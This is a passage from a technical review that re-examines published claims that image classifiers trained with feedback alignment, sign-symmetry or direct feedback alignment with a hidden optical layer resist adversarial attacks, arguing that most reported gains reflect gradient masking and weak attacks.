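If the images fail to transfer, the target may be robust, or the two models may have different weak points. In the worked example, if the attacker trains a second model whose score rises with $x_1$ and falls with $x_2$, an attack on that model would lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$, as the feedback gradient did. The target's score would again stop at 0.1, even though the target is still easy to fool at that $\varepsilon$. A network trained with feedback alignment will often differ from one trained with backpropagation in its weights and accuracy, so poor transfer between them is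 not surprising.

Carlini and colleagues advise attackers to make the substitute as similar to the target as possible, train it on the same data, and use images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Attacking several substitutes at once works even better. For a feedback-alignment network, a good substitute would be a second network with the same design and learning rule, attacked through its forward weights. An attacker who already has the target's forward weights doesn't need a substitute.

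Gradient-free attacks query the target itself, so differences between models do not matter, but these attacks can need many queries. An attacker who estimates a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time needs 3,073 forward passes on a CIFAR-10 image for a single step of PGD, and more than 61,000 for twenty steps. Square and HopSkipJump need far fewer, but Carlini and colleagues say that attacks needing over 100,000 queries are not abnormal. A failure after 1,000 queries may mean only that the attacker stopped too soon. One can test this by doubling the number of queries and seeing whether the success rate rises.

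Saturation can also affect some gradient-free attacks. Square uses small changes in the class scores to guide its search, but if the attacker gives it probabilities that have all rounded to 1 and 0, most changes to the image will have no visible effect. Using logits avoids this problem, as does using Boundary or HopSkipJump, which need only the predicted class. Random noise is the weakest test because it barely moves the score of an image with thousands of pixels. It is still worth running because it takes almost no compute and a success would be strong evidence that the network is not robust.

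Running both kinds of attack on the same network is the most informative test. Gradient attacks have more information, so they should almost always do better than gradient-free attacks, on individual images as well as on average. Carlini and colleagues call it strong evidence of gradient masking when a gradient-free attack succeeds on many images where the gradient attack failed. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout's results fit this pattern, since feedback alignment had an advantage under PGD but not under Square.

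Carlini and colleagues also suggest attacking a similar model that lacks the defence. For feedback alignment, a simple control experiment is to attach random feedback matrices to a network already trained with backpropagation and attack it through those matrices. Networks trained with backpropagation are known to be easy to fool, so if this one also seems to resist the attack, the resistance comes from the random matrices in the attacker's backward pass, not from the learning rule.

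## Feedback alignment and sign-symmetry under each kind of attack

Four studies compare these networks with backpropagation networks under attack. Studies by Akrout, by Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout, and by Berriche and colleagues found large advantages under white-box attacks, but the attacker in all three seems to have followed the feedback gradient. Lin and Sengupta (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, also attacked through the forward weights and concluded that the advantage was largely an artefact. Each study includes at least one attack that avoids the target's feedback weights, which provides a check on the large advantages.

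### Attacks through the feedback weights

Akrout trained LeNets (small convolutional networks) with BP or FA on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, a ten-step version that amounts to PGD, and a ten-step version with momentum (decay factor 0.8). The perturbation size ε ranged from 0 to 1 in increments of 0.1. Akrout notes that an attacker can compute the gradient through either the transposed forward weights or the random feedback weights, and used the feedback weights to attack the FA networks.

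On MNIST, the BP network's accuracy fell to zero as ε grew, while the FA network stayed near 97% under all three attacks.

That curve is flatter than even a useless attack should produce. Randomly adding or subtracting 1 at every pixel obscures the digit. If the program also clips pixels to their valid range, every pixel becomes fully black or fully white, regardless of its original value. A network that still classifies 97% of the digits correctly has probably received images that hardly changed. Most likely, the feedback gradient was exactly zero for most pixels, so the attack did not change them. Saturation could cause this, although the BP network learned the same digits and its gradient did not vanish. Akrout does not report the logits, which would settle the question.

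On CIFAR-10, the FA network lost accuracy more slowly than the BP network as ε grew. Akrout calls the gap in accuracy significant, particularly for ε below ½. Most of that range is far above the usual ε of 8/255, and a large gap near ½ mainly shows that the attack on the FA network was weak.

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout repeated the comparison with more rules and a deeper network. They trained one set of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and another with Adam. They ran the white-box attacks on the full test set, with ε up to 0.1, about three times the usual size. The table shows the results beside the same networks' errors on unaltered images.

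| Rule | Clean error (SGD / Adam) | White-box attacks | Few-pixel attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 8.63% / 10.01% | large loss | reference | reference |
| uSF | 10.05% / 10.59% | large loss | better than BP | no gain |
| brSF | 11.02% / 11.08% | smaller loss than uSF | better than BP | no gain |
| frSF | 11.20% / 11.22% | smaller loss than uSF | better than BP | no gain |
| FA | 32.16% / 29.59% | little loss | better than BP | no gain |
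| DFA | 45.94% / 32.16% | little loss | no gain reported | no gain |

The attacks came from Torchattacks, a general-purpose package that computes gradients with the deep learning library PyTorch. BioTorch's layers use the feedback weights in their backward pass, so the package received the feedback gradient unless someone replaced those layers first. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout do not mention replacing them, and they expected the attacks to fail because of noise in these gradients.

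One of the white-box attacks is a version of PGD that averages the gradient over several evaluations (labelled APGD in the study, a name that others use for AutoAttack's version of PGD). Averaging helps against a defence that adds fresh randomness to every prediction. But the random matrices in feedback alignment are fixed, so every evaluation gives the same wrong vector and averaging does not correct it.

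Accuracy under white-box attack rose with the amount of randomness in the feedback. It was lowest for BP and uSF, higher for the two rules that add random magnitudes, and highest for FA and DFA. Gradient masking would produce this order. But error on clean inputs followed nearly the same order, and Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout interpret the result as an example of the known trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The white-box results alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

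The size of the effect is a better reason for doubt. An FA network that barely loses accuracy is still near 68 or 70% at ε = 0.1. The best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches about 75% with perturbations less than a third as large, after adversarial training that takes a great deal of compute. It would be very surprising if a ResNet-20 trained with random feedback matrices and no defence came close to that.

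Berriche and colleagues used sign-symmetry only at the end of training. They took AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks already trained on ImageNet with backpropagation (BP), attached a new output layer, and fine-tuned all the weights for 10 or 20 epochs with either BP or one of the three sign-symmetry rules. They then attacked the networks with FGSM and five-step PGD with step size ε/3, using ε from 0.001 to 0.5. The networks fine-tuned with BP lost accuracy quickly as ε increased, with ResNet-18 at zero by ε = 0.1, while the sign-symmetry networks declined gradually. The accuracy gap reached 71.88 points in several configurations.

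The networks in each comparison started from the same pretrained weights and then trained at a low learning rate, so they probably stayed more alike than networks trained from scratch would. This makes a 72-point difference in true robustness harder to believe. The attacker's gradient can differ even between similar networks, because the software switches completely to the new backward rule, however little the forward weights change.

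Berriche and colleagues describe testing on 5,000 images per dataset, but the reported accuracies may come from a single batch of 32. The classification accuracies in the paper's tables are all multiples of 1/32, allowing for rounding (71.88% is 23/32, for example). Averages over 5,000 images would almost never all fit that pattern, and the training batches held 32 images. If the figures do come from one batch, each image is worth about 3 percentage points. A gap of 23 images out of 32 would still be much too large to be chance, but a gap of one or two would not be evidence of a real difference.

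Berriche and colleagues ran the same comparison on image retrieval, where a network turns each image into a 32-bit code and a search returns the stored images with the most similar codes. The attacks try to change a query's code. For VGG-16 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet at ε = 0.5, the mean average precision (a score for how many of the top results are relevant) was about 12% after fine-tuning with BP and about 40% with sign-symmetry. But at ε = 0.5 an attacker could replace every query with the same grey image, which would return the same results for all 100 classes and score close to zero. The attacks were therefore weaker than they could have been on both kinds of network, and more so on the sign-symmetry networks. Berriche and colleagues say that they chose the settings for these attacks to save computation rather than to make them as strong as possible.

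They attribute this to sign-symmetry's use of approximate gradients, which obscure the exact gradient that an attacker needs. That is more or less a definition of gradient masking, but they do not present it as a problem. They do point out that the standard white-box attacks are designed for networks trained with BP, and they call for attacks designed for biologically plausible rules, which would make the comparison fairer.

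### Attacks through the forward weights

A white-box attacker has little to build beyond a copy of the network with the same weights and ordinary backward rules. Lin and Sengupta did this and called it a "hybrid attack". Most of their networks were spiking, which adds a separate complication.

A spiking neuron communicates in all-or-nothing pulses over a series of time steps. In the common leaky integrate-and-fire model, the neuron keeps a running total $u_t$, called the membrane potential, which leaks away at a rate set by $\beta$ and grows with the incoming spikes $s_t$:

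$$u_t = \beta u_{t-1} + W s_t, \qquad z_t = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } u_t > \vartheta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the potential passes the threshold $\vartheta$, the neuron emits a spike ($z_t = 1$) and its potential drops again. Because the output jumps from 0 to 1, its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined, so the network has no useful true gradient.

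Researchers train such networks with a surrogate gradient. The forward pass keeps the jump, while the backward pass uses the derivative of a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Attackers who use BPDA make the same substitution. Backpropagation through time (BPTT) then treats each time step as another layer and applies the chain rule across all the steps.

BPTT still needs weight transport and must also store the whole history of the network's activity. Local learning rules avoid some of this. *NeuroTrain* (2026), a survey of such rules, defines local learning as training in which each update uses information available at the synapse, neuron or layer, instead of exact gradients propagated through the entire network. The definition concerns how an algorithm works, so an algorithm can meet it without faithfully modelling the brain.

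Lin and Sengupta compared BPTT with FA, DFA and local-error learning (LE), in which each layer learns from its own error. They used LeNet-5 networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network for DVS Gesture, a dataset of hand gestures recorded by a camera that registers brightness changes as separate events. They chose small networks so that the local rules' trouble with larger ones would not distort the comparison. The table gives the clean accuracy of the feedforward versions, averaged over five runs.

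| Rule | MNIST, spiking | CIFAR-10, spiking | CIFAR-10, non-spiking | DVS Gesture, spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 99.31% | 74.50% | 74.41% | 90.00% |
| FA | 99.08% | 71.16% | 71.12% | 89.69% |
| DFA | 98.27% | 68.20% | 68.34% | 87.05% |
| LE | 97.94% | 63.20% | 64.61% | 86.29% |

On CIFAR-10, FA is about three points less accurate than BP here, compared with about 20 in the ResNet-20s that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout attacked. The smaller gap makes the comparison much fairer, though the BP networks here are also much less accurate than a ResNet.

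Lin and Sengupta's first experiment was about the attacker's gradient. They replaced the transposed weight matrices in the backward pass with fixed random ones, one layer at a time, and ran FGSM after each replacement. The attack became weaker with each random matrix up to the fourth, then got no weaker. If the forward weights stayed the same throughout, only the attack can have changed. However, Lin and Sengupta describe the experiment as a comparison of training methods, so the forward weights may have changed too. Either way, the steady weakening is what one would expect if each random matrix removes some of the information that connects the error to the image.

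The hybrid attack then works as follows:

1. Build a new network with the same layers as the target, but with BP's backward pass.
2. Copy all of the target's weights into it.
3. Run FGSM on the copy, so that the error reaches the image through the copied weights.
4. Show the altered image to the target.

Lin and Sengupta call the new network a surrogate and explain the attack in terms of transferability, which is misleading in the white-box case. The copy has the target's architecture and all of its weights, so it computes the same function and has the same gradient, and the attack does not have to transfer between models. This gradient is the true input gradient for the non-spiking networks. For the spiking networks it is a surrogate gradient, because nothing better exists, but it is still computed through the real forward weights.

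They compared hybrid FGSM with two versions that used the learning rule's own feedback. One computed the gradient across all time steps, and the other computed it from average firing rates. Under these two feedback-based attacks, networks trained with FA, DFA and LE consistently lost less accuracy than BP networks on all three datasets, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Hybrid FGSM was the strongest of the three attacks. The same held when they used PGD and when they attacked non-spiking networks. They concluded that the apparent resilience is "largely an artifact of gradient obfuscation".

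This is the most direct evidence available that the white-box advantage of FA and DFA comes mainly from the attacker's choice of gradient. It doesn't show that the advantage is zero, because the hybrid attack's lead over the others on each network is a comparison between attacks rather than learning rules. The word "largely" also allows for some remaining difference between the rules.

The measure they used makes a small difference hard to interpret. They report the loss in accuracy relative to clean accuracy,

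$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{clean accuracy} - \text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

A modest advantage in relative loss can be no advantage in robust accuracy, or even a disadvantage. If an attack reduces the spiking BP and LE networks on CIFAR-10 to 30% accuracy, the BP network has lost 60% of its clean accuracy and the LE network 53%, so LE looks more robust even though both classify the same share of attacked images correctly. If both lose 60%, the BP network ends up at 29.8% and the LE network at 25.3%. This discrepancy between the two measures is small for FA, whose clean accuracy is close to BP's.

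Their PGD attack was also weak, with only three steps of 0.07. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the allowed range for a pixel is only 0.063 wide, so every step moves the pixel to one limit or the other, and the attack amounts to three rounds of FGSM. On MNIST, the largest ε was 96/255, or 0.38, but three steps from the original image can move a pixel by at most 0.21. PGD with many small steps might well find adversarial examples that this attack missed, in the BP networks as well as the others.

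Non-spiking networks were more vulnerable to hybrid FGSM than spiking ones. Lin and Sengupta attribute this to spikes turning continuous values into discrete ones, which reduces the effect of small changes. That may be right, but the attack on spiking networks also relied on a surrogate gradient, while the attack on non-spiking networks used the exact one, so some of the difference could again come from the quality of the attack. Recurrent spiking networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, resisted the hybrid attack better than feedforward ones, except when trained with FA on CIFAR-10. Lin and Sengupta have no firm explanation for the exception.

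They also warn that if adversarial training generates its attacks using the feedback gradient, the network learns to resist only weak adversarial examples and remains vulnerable to strong ones.

Lin and Sengupta did not test sign-symmetry, so the 72-point gap that Berriche and colleagues found has not faced this attack.

### Adversarial examples from another network

Akrout had evidence that FA networks are easy to fool long before the hybrid attack. In the same paper, adversarial images made with the BP network's true gradient fooled the FA network on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

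These images satisfied the same limit on ε as the ones that had left the FA network at 97% accuracy. Adversarial examples therefore existed within that limit, but the attack through the feedback weights had failed to find them. Akrout nevertheless writes in the abstract that FA networks "can be harder to fool, providing actual robustness". The transfer result contradicts this on the dataset where the claim is strongest. In the closing discussion, Akrout is more careful and claims only that, on MNIST, FA networks are robust to adversarial examples generated with FA.

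The abstract also reports that adversarial examples made on the FA network do not transfer to the BP network. This is true on MNIST but unremarkable, because the images did not fool the FA network either and so were not adversarial examples. The result does support the suspicion that the attack had barely altered them, since a BP network with no training on noise should do badly on digits whose pixels have all moved by a large amount in any direction. On CIFAR-10, images made on the FA network did fool the BP network, and did so more often as ε rose. Plain noise of the same size might have done the same, so it would have been a useful comparison.

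Lin and Sengupta also ran a transfer attack in which the attacker knows the target's architecture but not its weights, and so builds the adversarial examples on a source network of the same design. Conventionally, the source network uses the target's learning rule, including its error path, so the attacker computes the examples with the feedback gradient. The attack was stronger when the source network's weights were first copied into a version with BP's backward pass. Random feedback can therefore weaken a transfer attack too, if the attacker builds the examples on an FA network without correcting the gradient. A report that an FA network "resists transfer attacks" is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker computed the gradient on the source network.

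### Attacks that use no gradient

Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout found that none of the alternative rules improved robustness to Square. They tested 500 images because the attack needs so many queries, which gives each accuracy a margin of error of about four points either way. A small advantage could fall within that margin, but one as large as they saw under PGD could not. Both attacks limit the largest change to any pixel, so they test the same kind of robustness. FA networks kept their accuracy when the attack relied on feedback gradients but lost it under Square, which uses no gradients.

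FA and the sign-symmetry rules did, however, resist the few-pixel attack better than BP. This attack changes one to five pixels by any amount. It chooses the pixels and colours by differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidate changes, combines them into new ones and retains those that work best. The search uses no gradients that could be masked, so the result is some evidence of a real difference between the networks. It doesn't support the claim about PGD, but it is compatible with the Square result, because a network can depend less on single pixels and still be easy to fool with a faint change to the whole image.

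Berriche and colleagues included the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump to show that sign-symmetry affects only attacks that rely on gradients. They expected each attack to work equally well on all the networks. Three architectures, three datasets, three sign-symmetry rules and two attacks give 54 comparisons with BP. Sign-symmetry did better in 24, worse in 21 and the same in 9, if figures that differ only in rounding count as the same.

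Some individual differences are large, and they go in both directions. For VGG-16 on MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, accuracy under HopSkipJump was 68.7% after fine-tuning with BP and 3.1% with brSF. For AlexNet on ImageNet under the Boundary attack, accuracy was 6.25% with BP and 28.1% with brSF. If each figure comes from 32 images, the second difference amounts to seven images.

Another problem with the MS COCO results is that the ResNet-18 fine-tuned with BP was more accurate under attack than on clean images. Its accuracy was 53.1% on clean images, 68.7% under the Boundary attack and 59.3% under HopSkipJump. An attack that starts from correctly classified images cannot raise accuracy on them, so the clean and attacked figures must come from different images, or something else changed between the two measurements. Both attacks also search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification,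 so the accuracy depends on how large a change counts as a success and how many queries the attacker gets. The paper states neither for these tests. The results rule out a consistent 50- or 70-point lead for sign-symmetry, but they are too noisy to reveal a five-point lead.

### The same networks under every kind of attack

The closest thing to a replication is *Neural Architecture Search with Mixed Bio-inspired Learning Rules* (Hamzaoui and Baghdadi, 2025), from the same laboratory as the fine-tuning study. Hamzaoui and Baghdadi used BioTorch's code to train ResNet-56s on CIFAR-10 with FA, each sign-symmetry rule and BP. They mainly studied BioNAS, which automatically searches for a network design and picks a learning rule for each layer. They tested the resulting network and the ResNets against white-box, transfer and gradient-free attacks.

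| Attack | Largest ε | FA | uSF | frSF | brSF | BP | BioNAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.8% | 91.6% | 89.8% | 89.8% | 92.0% | 95.16% |
| FGSM | 0.35 | 61.7% | 14.6% | 18.8% | 73.4% | 12.5% | 61.1% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.35 | 63.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.6% |
| AutoAttack's PGD, 50 steps | 8/255 | 33.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 67.0% |
| Square | 8/255 | 34.6% | 53.4% | 55.3% | 46.6% | 51.6% | 58.54% |
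| Transfer | 8/255 | 25.0% | 51.04% | 46.25% | 44.38% | 44.7% | 53.54% |
| Five pixels | no limit | 38.0% | 34.4% | 35.4% | 38.0% | 28.2% | 84.9% |

The FA column has several of the warning signs of gradient masking. PGD with a limit of 0.35 left 63.3% accuracy, while a better-tuned PGD with a limit of 0.03 left 33.6%, although the larger limit allows everything that the smaller one does. The transfer attack, a single FGSM step computed on a model from RobustBench, did more damage than either. A white-box attacker could have used those same images, so the white-box figures overstate FA's robustness by at least the difference. (Almost all the gradient-attack figures for the ResNets are multiples of 1/128, which suggests a single batch of 128 images, so differences of a few points are not reliable.)

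The 0.35 limit on PGD is also misleading. The attack started at a random point within the limit and then took ten steps of 2/255, which together can move a pixel by at most 0.08. Most of the perturbation was therefore random noise rather than the result of following the gradient.

FA did worse than BP under both Square and transfer, even after allowing for its lower clean accuracy. It kept 53% of that accuracy under Square and 38% under transfer, compared with 56% and 49% for BP. This agrees with the earlier ResNet-20 results. The few-pixel results also agree with them, as every alternative rule again beat BP, by 6 to 10 points with five pixels changed. That attack used a short search (ten candidates for ten rounds), so a longer one would presumably lower the accuracy of every rule.

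The sign-symmetry results are surprising. All three rules fell to 0% accuracy under both versions of PGD, as BP did, whereas the fine-tuned networks kept most of their accuracy. If Hamzaoui and Baghdadi attacked through BioTorch's own backward rules, as seems likely, then even the sign-symmetric feedback gradient was good enough to fool the network on every image. This would make sense if it behaves like a substitute gradient in BPDA, which is roughly right at each step and so needs more steps. Berriche and colleagues took five steps, while the attacks here took ten and fifty. The two studies also used different networks and training, so the number of steps may not fully explain the difference. Still, the results show that ResNet-56s trained with sign-symmetry are not robust at 8/255, because an image that fools the network is an adversarial example however the attacker found it. Under FGSM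 alone, brSF would have ranked as the most robust rule, with 73.4% accuracy.

Square left the same networks with accuracies of 47 to 55%, so those zeros mean that it missed adversarial examples for about half of the images. FA's 34.6% under Square is likely far too high for the same reason.

FA's accuracy never fell below 25% under any of the full-image attacks, whereas that of BP and sign-symmetry fell to zero. The comparison is unequal because the attack that reduced the others to zero used a good gradient on those networks and a poor one on FA. An equal comparison would require running the fifty-step attack through the FA network's forward weights, which Hamzaoui and Baghdadi do not report doing.

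BioNAS has the most impressive results in the table. The BioNAS paper attributes this robustness to the mixture of learning rules, arguing that the attacker faces a moving target because different layers handle the gradient differently. But the target doesn't move during an attack, because training is over and the forward weights are fixed. Square and transfer attacks also did more damage to BioNAS than either version of PGD, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. Under Square, BioNAS kept 62% of its clean accuracy, the same as the ResNet-56 trained with frSF alone.

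The BioNAS network has a much larger lead with five pixels changed, where it scores 84.9%, and gradient masking cannot explain it. The training procedure might, because Hamzaoui and Baghdadi trained the BioNAS network with cutout, while the ResNets followed BioTorch's original recipe. Cutout blanks out a square of each training image, which teaches a network to cope with missing or wrong pixels. The architecture also differs. Training the BioNAS design with plain backpropagation and the same cutout would show how much of the lead comes from the learning rules, but their robustness comparison doesn't include such a network.

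## Direct feedback alignment with hidden random weights

Most attacks on feedback-alignment networks used the feedback gradient, even though the attacker could have computed the true one. In *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent attackers from computing the true gradient. They added a layer of random weights to the network and ran it on an optical device, so that nobody, including the network's owner, knew the weights. Because backpropagation cannot pass through such a layer, they trained the layers below it with DFA.

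### The optical layer

The device is an optical processing unit (OPU) from LightOn, the French company where most of the authors worked. It imprints a list of zeros and ones on a beam of light and shines the beam through a material that scatters it. The scattering mixes the inputs in the same way as multiplication by a large matrix $U$ of random complex numbers. A camera then records the brightness at each output point, so for a binary input $v$ the device computes

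$$y = |Uv|^2,$$

where the squared magnitude applies to each entry separately.

Cappelli and colleagues replaced the second of VGG-16's three fully connected layers with this layer. A sign function turns the output of the layer below into the binary input the device needs. The layer above the device trains by backpropagation. The layer below it receives the output error through a fixed random matrix, as in DFA, and the convolutional layers then train by backpropagation from that layer's error signal.

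The backward path to the convolutional layers therefore has only one random link. This may be why the networks in the transfer tests had 80 to 85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 54 to 68% for the DFA networks that Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout attacked.

### What hiding the weights can protect

An attacker can overcome gradient masking with a better calculation, but hiding the weights withholds numbers that the calculation needs. This protection lasts until someone obtains or approximates the weights. Neither method makes the network itself robust, because adversarial examples can remain just as close to the original inputs.

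The optical network masks its gradient with a sign function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, and hides the matrix $U$. An attacker can get past the masking with BPDA, but the hidden matrix is a harder obstacle.

Carlini and colleagues require a defender's secret to be easy to replace and hard to extract. The defence roughly meets the first condition. Cappelli and colleagues note that changing the wavelength of the light produces a new random matrix, after which only the classifier at the top needs fine-tuning. Whether the defence meets the second condition depends on how hard it is to measure $U$.

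### Results on VGG-16

Cappelli and colleagues compared the optical network with an ordinary VGG-16 trained by backpropagation. They used the real device for the white-box and transfer tests but simulated it for the gradient-free tests.

| Attack | Device | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD, 50 steps | real | 20 to 40 points more accuracy (range over both datasets) | see CIFAR-10 |
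| NES, 15,000 queries | simulated | success rate 5 points lower | about 1 point lower |
| Bandits, 15,000 queries | simulated | success rate 10 points lower | about 1 point lower |
| Parsimonious, 15,000 queries | simulated | success rate falls from 100% to 70% | from 100% to 76% |
| PGD transferred from a BP-trained VGG-16 | real | 15 to 45 points more accuracy | 3 to 10 points more |

The white-box attacker knew everything except $U$ and tried two substitutes for the missing part of the gradient. The first was the random DFA matrix from training. The second, which the paper calls BPDA, replaced the derivative of the sign function with that of a smooth curve, and $U$ with a new, independent random matrix. Because that matrix does not approximate $U$, the second attack was closer to feedback alignment than to BPDA, and its failure is only weak evidence that the layer cannot be approximated.

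An attacker could build a better substitute without using the device, by simulating an OPU with a new random matrix and retraining the layer above it on ordinary images. The defender would do the same fine-tuning after replacing $U$. The substitute would share the target's convolutional weights and probably make similar predictions. The attacker could then run PGD through the whole network. Cappelli and colleagues do not report such an attack.

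The gradient-free attacks do not need $U$. NES and bandits estimate the gradient from the network's outputs for many slightly altered images. The parsimonious attack sets blocks of pixels to the upper or lower limit of their range and searches for a combination that works. It was the strongest of the three, and its drop from 100% to 70% is the best evidence that the optical layer does more than limit what the attacker knows.

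Even so, a 70% attack success rate at ε = 8/256 means that only 30% of the correctly classified images are still classified correctly under attack. If the network's clean accuracy was about 85%, its robust accuracy was about 26%, far below the 75% that the best adversarially trained networks reach at almost the same ε under stronger attacks.

To find the source of the gain, Cappelli and colleagues trained networks with different parts of the defence, all to similar accuracy. DFA-based training alone did not help against the bandits attack. Adding either the sign function or the random projection lowered the attack's success rate by about 5 points, and adding both lowered it by 20. Against the parsimonious attack, the projection alone had almost no effect, the sign function alone lowered the success rate by 20 points, and the two together lowered it by 40.

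Cappelli and colleagues explain that the sign function makes the loss harder to optimise, even for an attack that uses no gradient. Most small changes to an image flip few or none of the signs, so the attacker learns little from each query. That makes adversarial examples harder to find but not necessarily rarer, much like the defence that kept only the largest activations in each layer. In the abstract of the conference version, *Adversarial Robustness by Design Through Analog Computing And Synthetic Gradients*, Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2022) credit the training method with robustness to black-box attacks as well as transfer attacks. That claim does not fit this ablation.

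### Does DFA training produce features that resist transfer?

The transfer ablation gave the opposite result. A VGG-16 trained with the DFA-based method resisted transferred adversarial images even without an optical layer. Adding the sign function did not reduce this resistance, but adding the random projection did. Cappelli and colleagues concluded that the training method alone was responsible and that it "builds robust features". The resistance remained when they froze these features and trained a classifier with an optical layer on top.

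The source of the transferred images was always a network trained with backpropagation, which allows an alternative explanation. As *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) points out, poor transfer may come from an incompatible pair of models instead of a robust target. To see why the experiment cannot separate these explanations, let $g$ be the target's true input gradient and $s$ the source's. One sign step on the source raises the target's loss by about

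$$\varepsilon\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i) = \varepsilon\,\rho\,\lVert g\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert g\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$. The number $\rho$ measures how well the two gradients agree in sign, and equals 1 when every sign matches. Halving $\rho$ weakens the transfer attack exactly as much as halving the target's gradient, but only the smaller gradient would protect against an attacker who computes $g$ directly.

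Using DFA-trained networks as sources would help to tell the two explanations apart:

| Source → target | If DFA features are robust | If the networks only differ | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP → BP | attack works | attack works | yes |
| BP → DFA | attack is weak | attack is weak | yes |
| DFA → another DFA | attack is weak | attack works | no |

Running ordinary PGD through the forward weights of the plain DFA-trained VGG-16 would be an easier and more decisive test. That network has no hidden weights and no sign function, so the attack would measure its robustness directly. Cappelli and colleagues do not report this test either.

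Their own hypothesis is close to the alternative explanation. They suggest that attacks on backpropagation features transfer poorly because DFA-based training finds a different optimum from backpropagation. This could be true even if the DFA optimum is no more robust.

Other transfer studies suggest that differences between networks can produce effects of this size. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that the success of transfer attacks correlated strongly with the similarity of the source and target models' gradients and with the smoothness of the source model. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (2021) designed networks whose input gradients were misaligned with those of a reference ResNet-34. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under PGD attacks from the reference network by 31%, in the middle of the range that Cappelli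 and colleagues found. The modified networks also resisted adversarial images made on some other networks, so attacks from a small set of source networks might not expose the weakness.

Similarity between models does not fully explain whether attacks transfer. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found that pretraining the source model helped attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class but not those aimed at any wrong class, and concluded that similarity is extremely difficult to define. Robust networks also tend to resist transferred attacks. In *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023), an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was a very difficult target, though success also depended heavily on the attacker's choice of source.

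Cappelli and colleagues tested two versions of the optical network, and the one with five points lower clean accuracy resisted transferred attacks better. The lower accuracy may have come with more robust features, or with less similarity to the network used to generate the attacks.

### ROPUST and adversarially trained networks

In *ROPUST*, Cappelli, Launay and colleagues (2021) applied the optical layer to nine already robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. They froze each network's convolutional layers and replaced its classifier with a fully connected layer, a sign function, an OPU with 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs, and a final layer. They used DFA to train the layer below the OPU. Training the new classifier on unaltered images took as little as ten minutes.

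All nine modified networks were more accurate than the originals under the four attacks in AutoAttack, and eight lost no clean accuracy. However, three of the four attacks rely on gradients, and the backward pass again used a new random matrix in place of $U$. Adversarial examples made on the original networks give a more useful comparison because they need no gradient through the OPU. These also did less damage to the modified networks than to the originals, but the attacker had optimised them against the original classifiers, which had since been replaced.

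An ablation in simulation, on one adversarially trained ResNet-18, removed one part of the defence at a time. Accuracy under the gradient attack dropped sharply when the attacker knew $U$. Knowing $U$ does not change how the network classifies any image, so this drop is strong evidence that most of the white-box gain came from hiding the weights.

Removing DFA also caused a large drop, which Cappelli and colleagues take as a sign that DFA produces partly robust features. But they also removed the sign function in this test, because backpropagation cannot train through it. Removing the sign function alone had made no difference, so it is unlikely to be the cause by itself, but it could still matter in combination with the training rule. It is unclear whether the attacker, like the training procedure, received the true $U$ in this test. If so, the weights were no longer hidden either.

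The same ablation is some evidence against the transfer claim, since removing DFA barely changed accuracy under transferred attacks. The test is limited because DFA had trained only one layer, on top of frozen convolutional features, whereas in the earlier VGG-16s it had also influenced the convolutional layers.

The modified network resisted the Square attack better than the original, but removing any part of the defence did not reduce the gain. Cappelli and colleagues then retrained the ordinary classifier from scratch on unaltered images, with no OPU or DFA, and found the same gain. They call this a mystery and do not attribute the gain to their defence. Since the retrained network is fully differentiable and has no hidden weights, a gradient attack could show whether it is more robust or whether Square's search is just less effective on it.

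### Measuring the hidden matrix

Hidden weights offer less protection the better an attacker can measure them. Gupta, Gribonval and colleagues (2019), in *Fast Optical System Identification by Numerical Interferometry*, had already measured them on LightOn's publicly available device. The camera records brightness but not phase, so they sent in test patterns and also the differences between those patterns and a few reference patterns. The measured intensities gave distances between points in the complex plane. They used these distances to locate each point, much as a receiver finds its position from its distances to known beacons, and could then recover the matrix by solving a linear problem.

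A matrix with 1,024 inputs and 32,768 outputs took 58 seconds to recover. The matrices in the white-box and transfer tests were smaller, with 8,000 outputs and at most 1,024 inputs. Cappelli and colleagues argue that recovery becomes slow and imprecise for larger matrices, citing 72 minutes and a relative error of 32%. Those figures match the largest test by Gupta and colleagues, which had 16,384 inputs and about 197,000 outputs. But the 32% in that test is the error in an image they reconstructed with the recovered matrix, not in the matrix itself.

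Cappelli and colleagues did consider this threat for ROPUST. They modelled the attacker's estimate as a mixture of $U$ and a random matrix,

$$U' = \alpha\,U\odot M + (1-\alpha)R,$$

where $M$ selects the columns that the attacker has recovered and $\alpha$ sets the accuracy. In simulation, robustness collapsed abruptly once the estimate was moderately good. They then used numerical experiments to place the method of Gupta and colleagues on this scale, and found that it fell where the defence was weakened but still better than the original network. Their explanation is that such methods look for a matrix that reproduces the device's outputs, which may differ from $U$ itself.

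That difference may not protect the network. Write $u$ for one row of $U$ as a column vector, and $\bar u$ for its complex conjugate. The corresponding output and its gradient are

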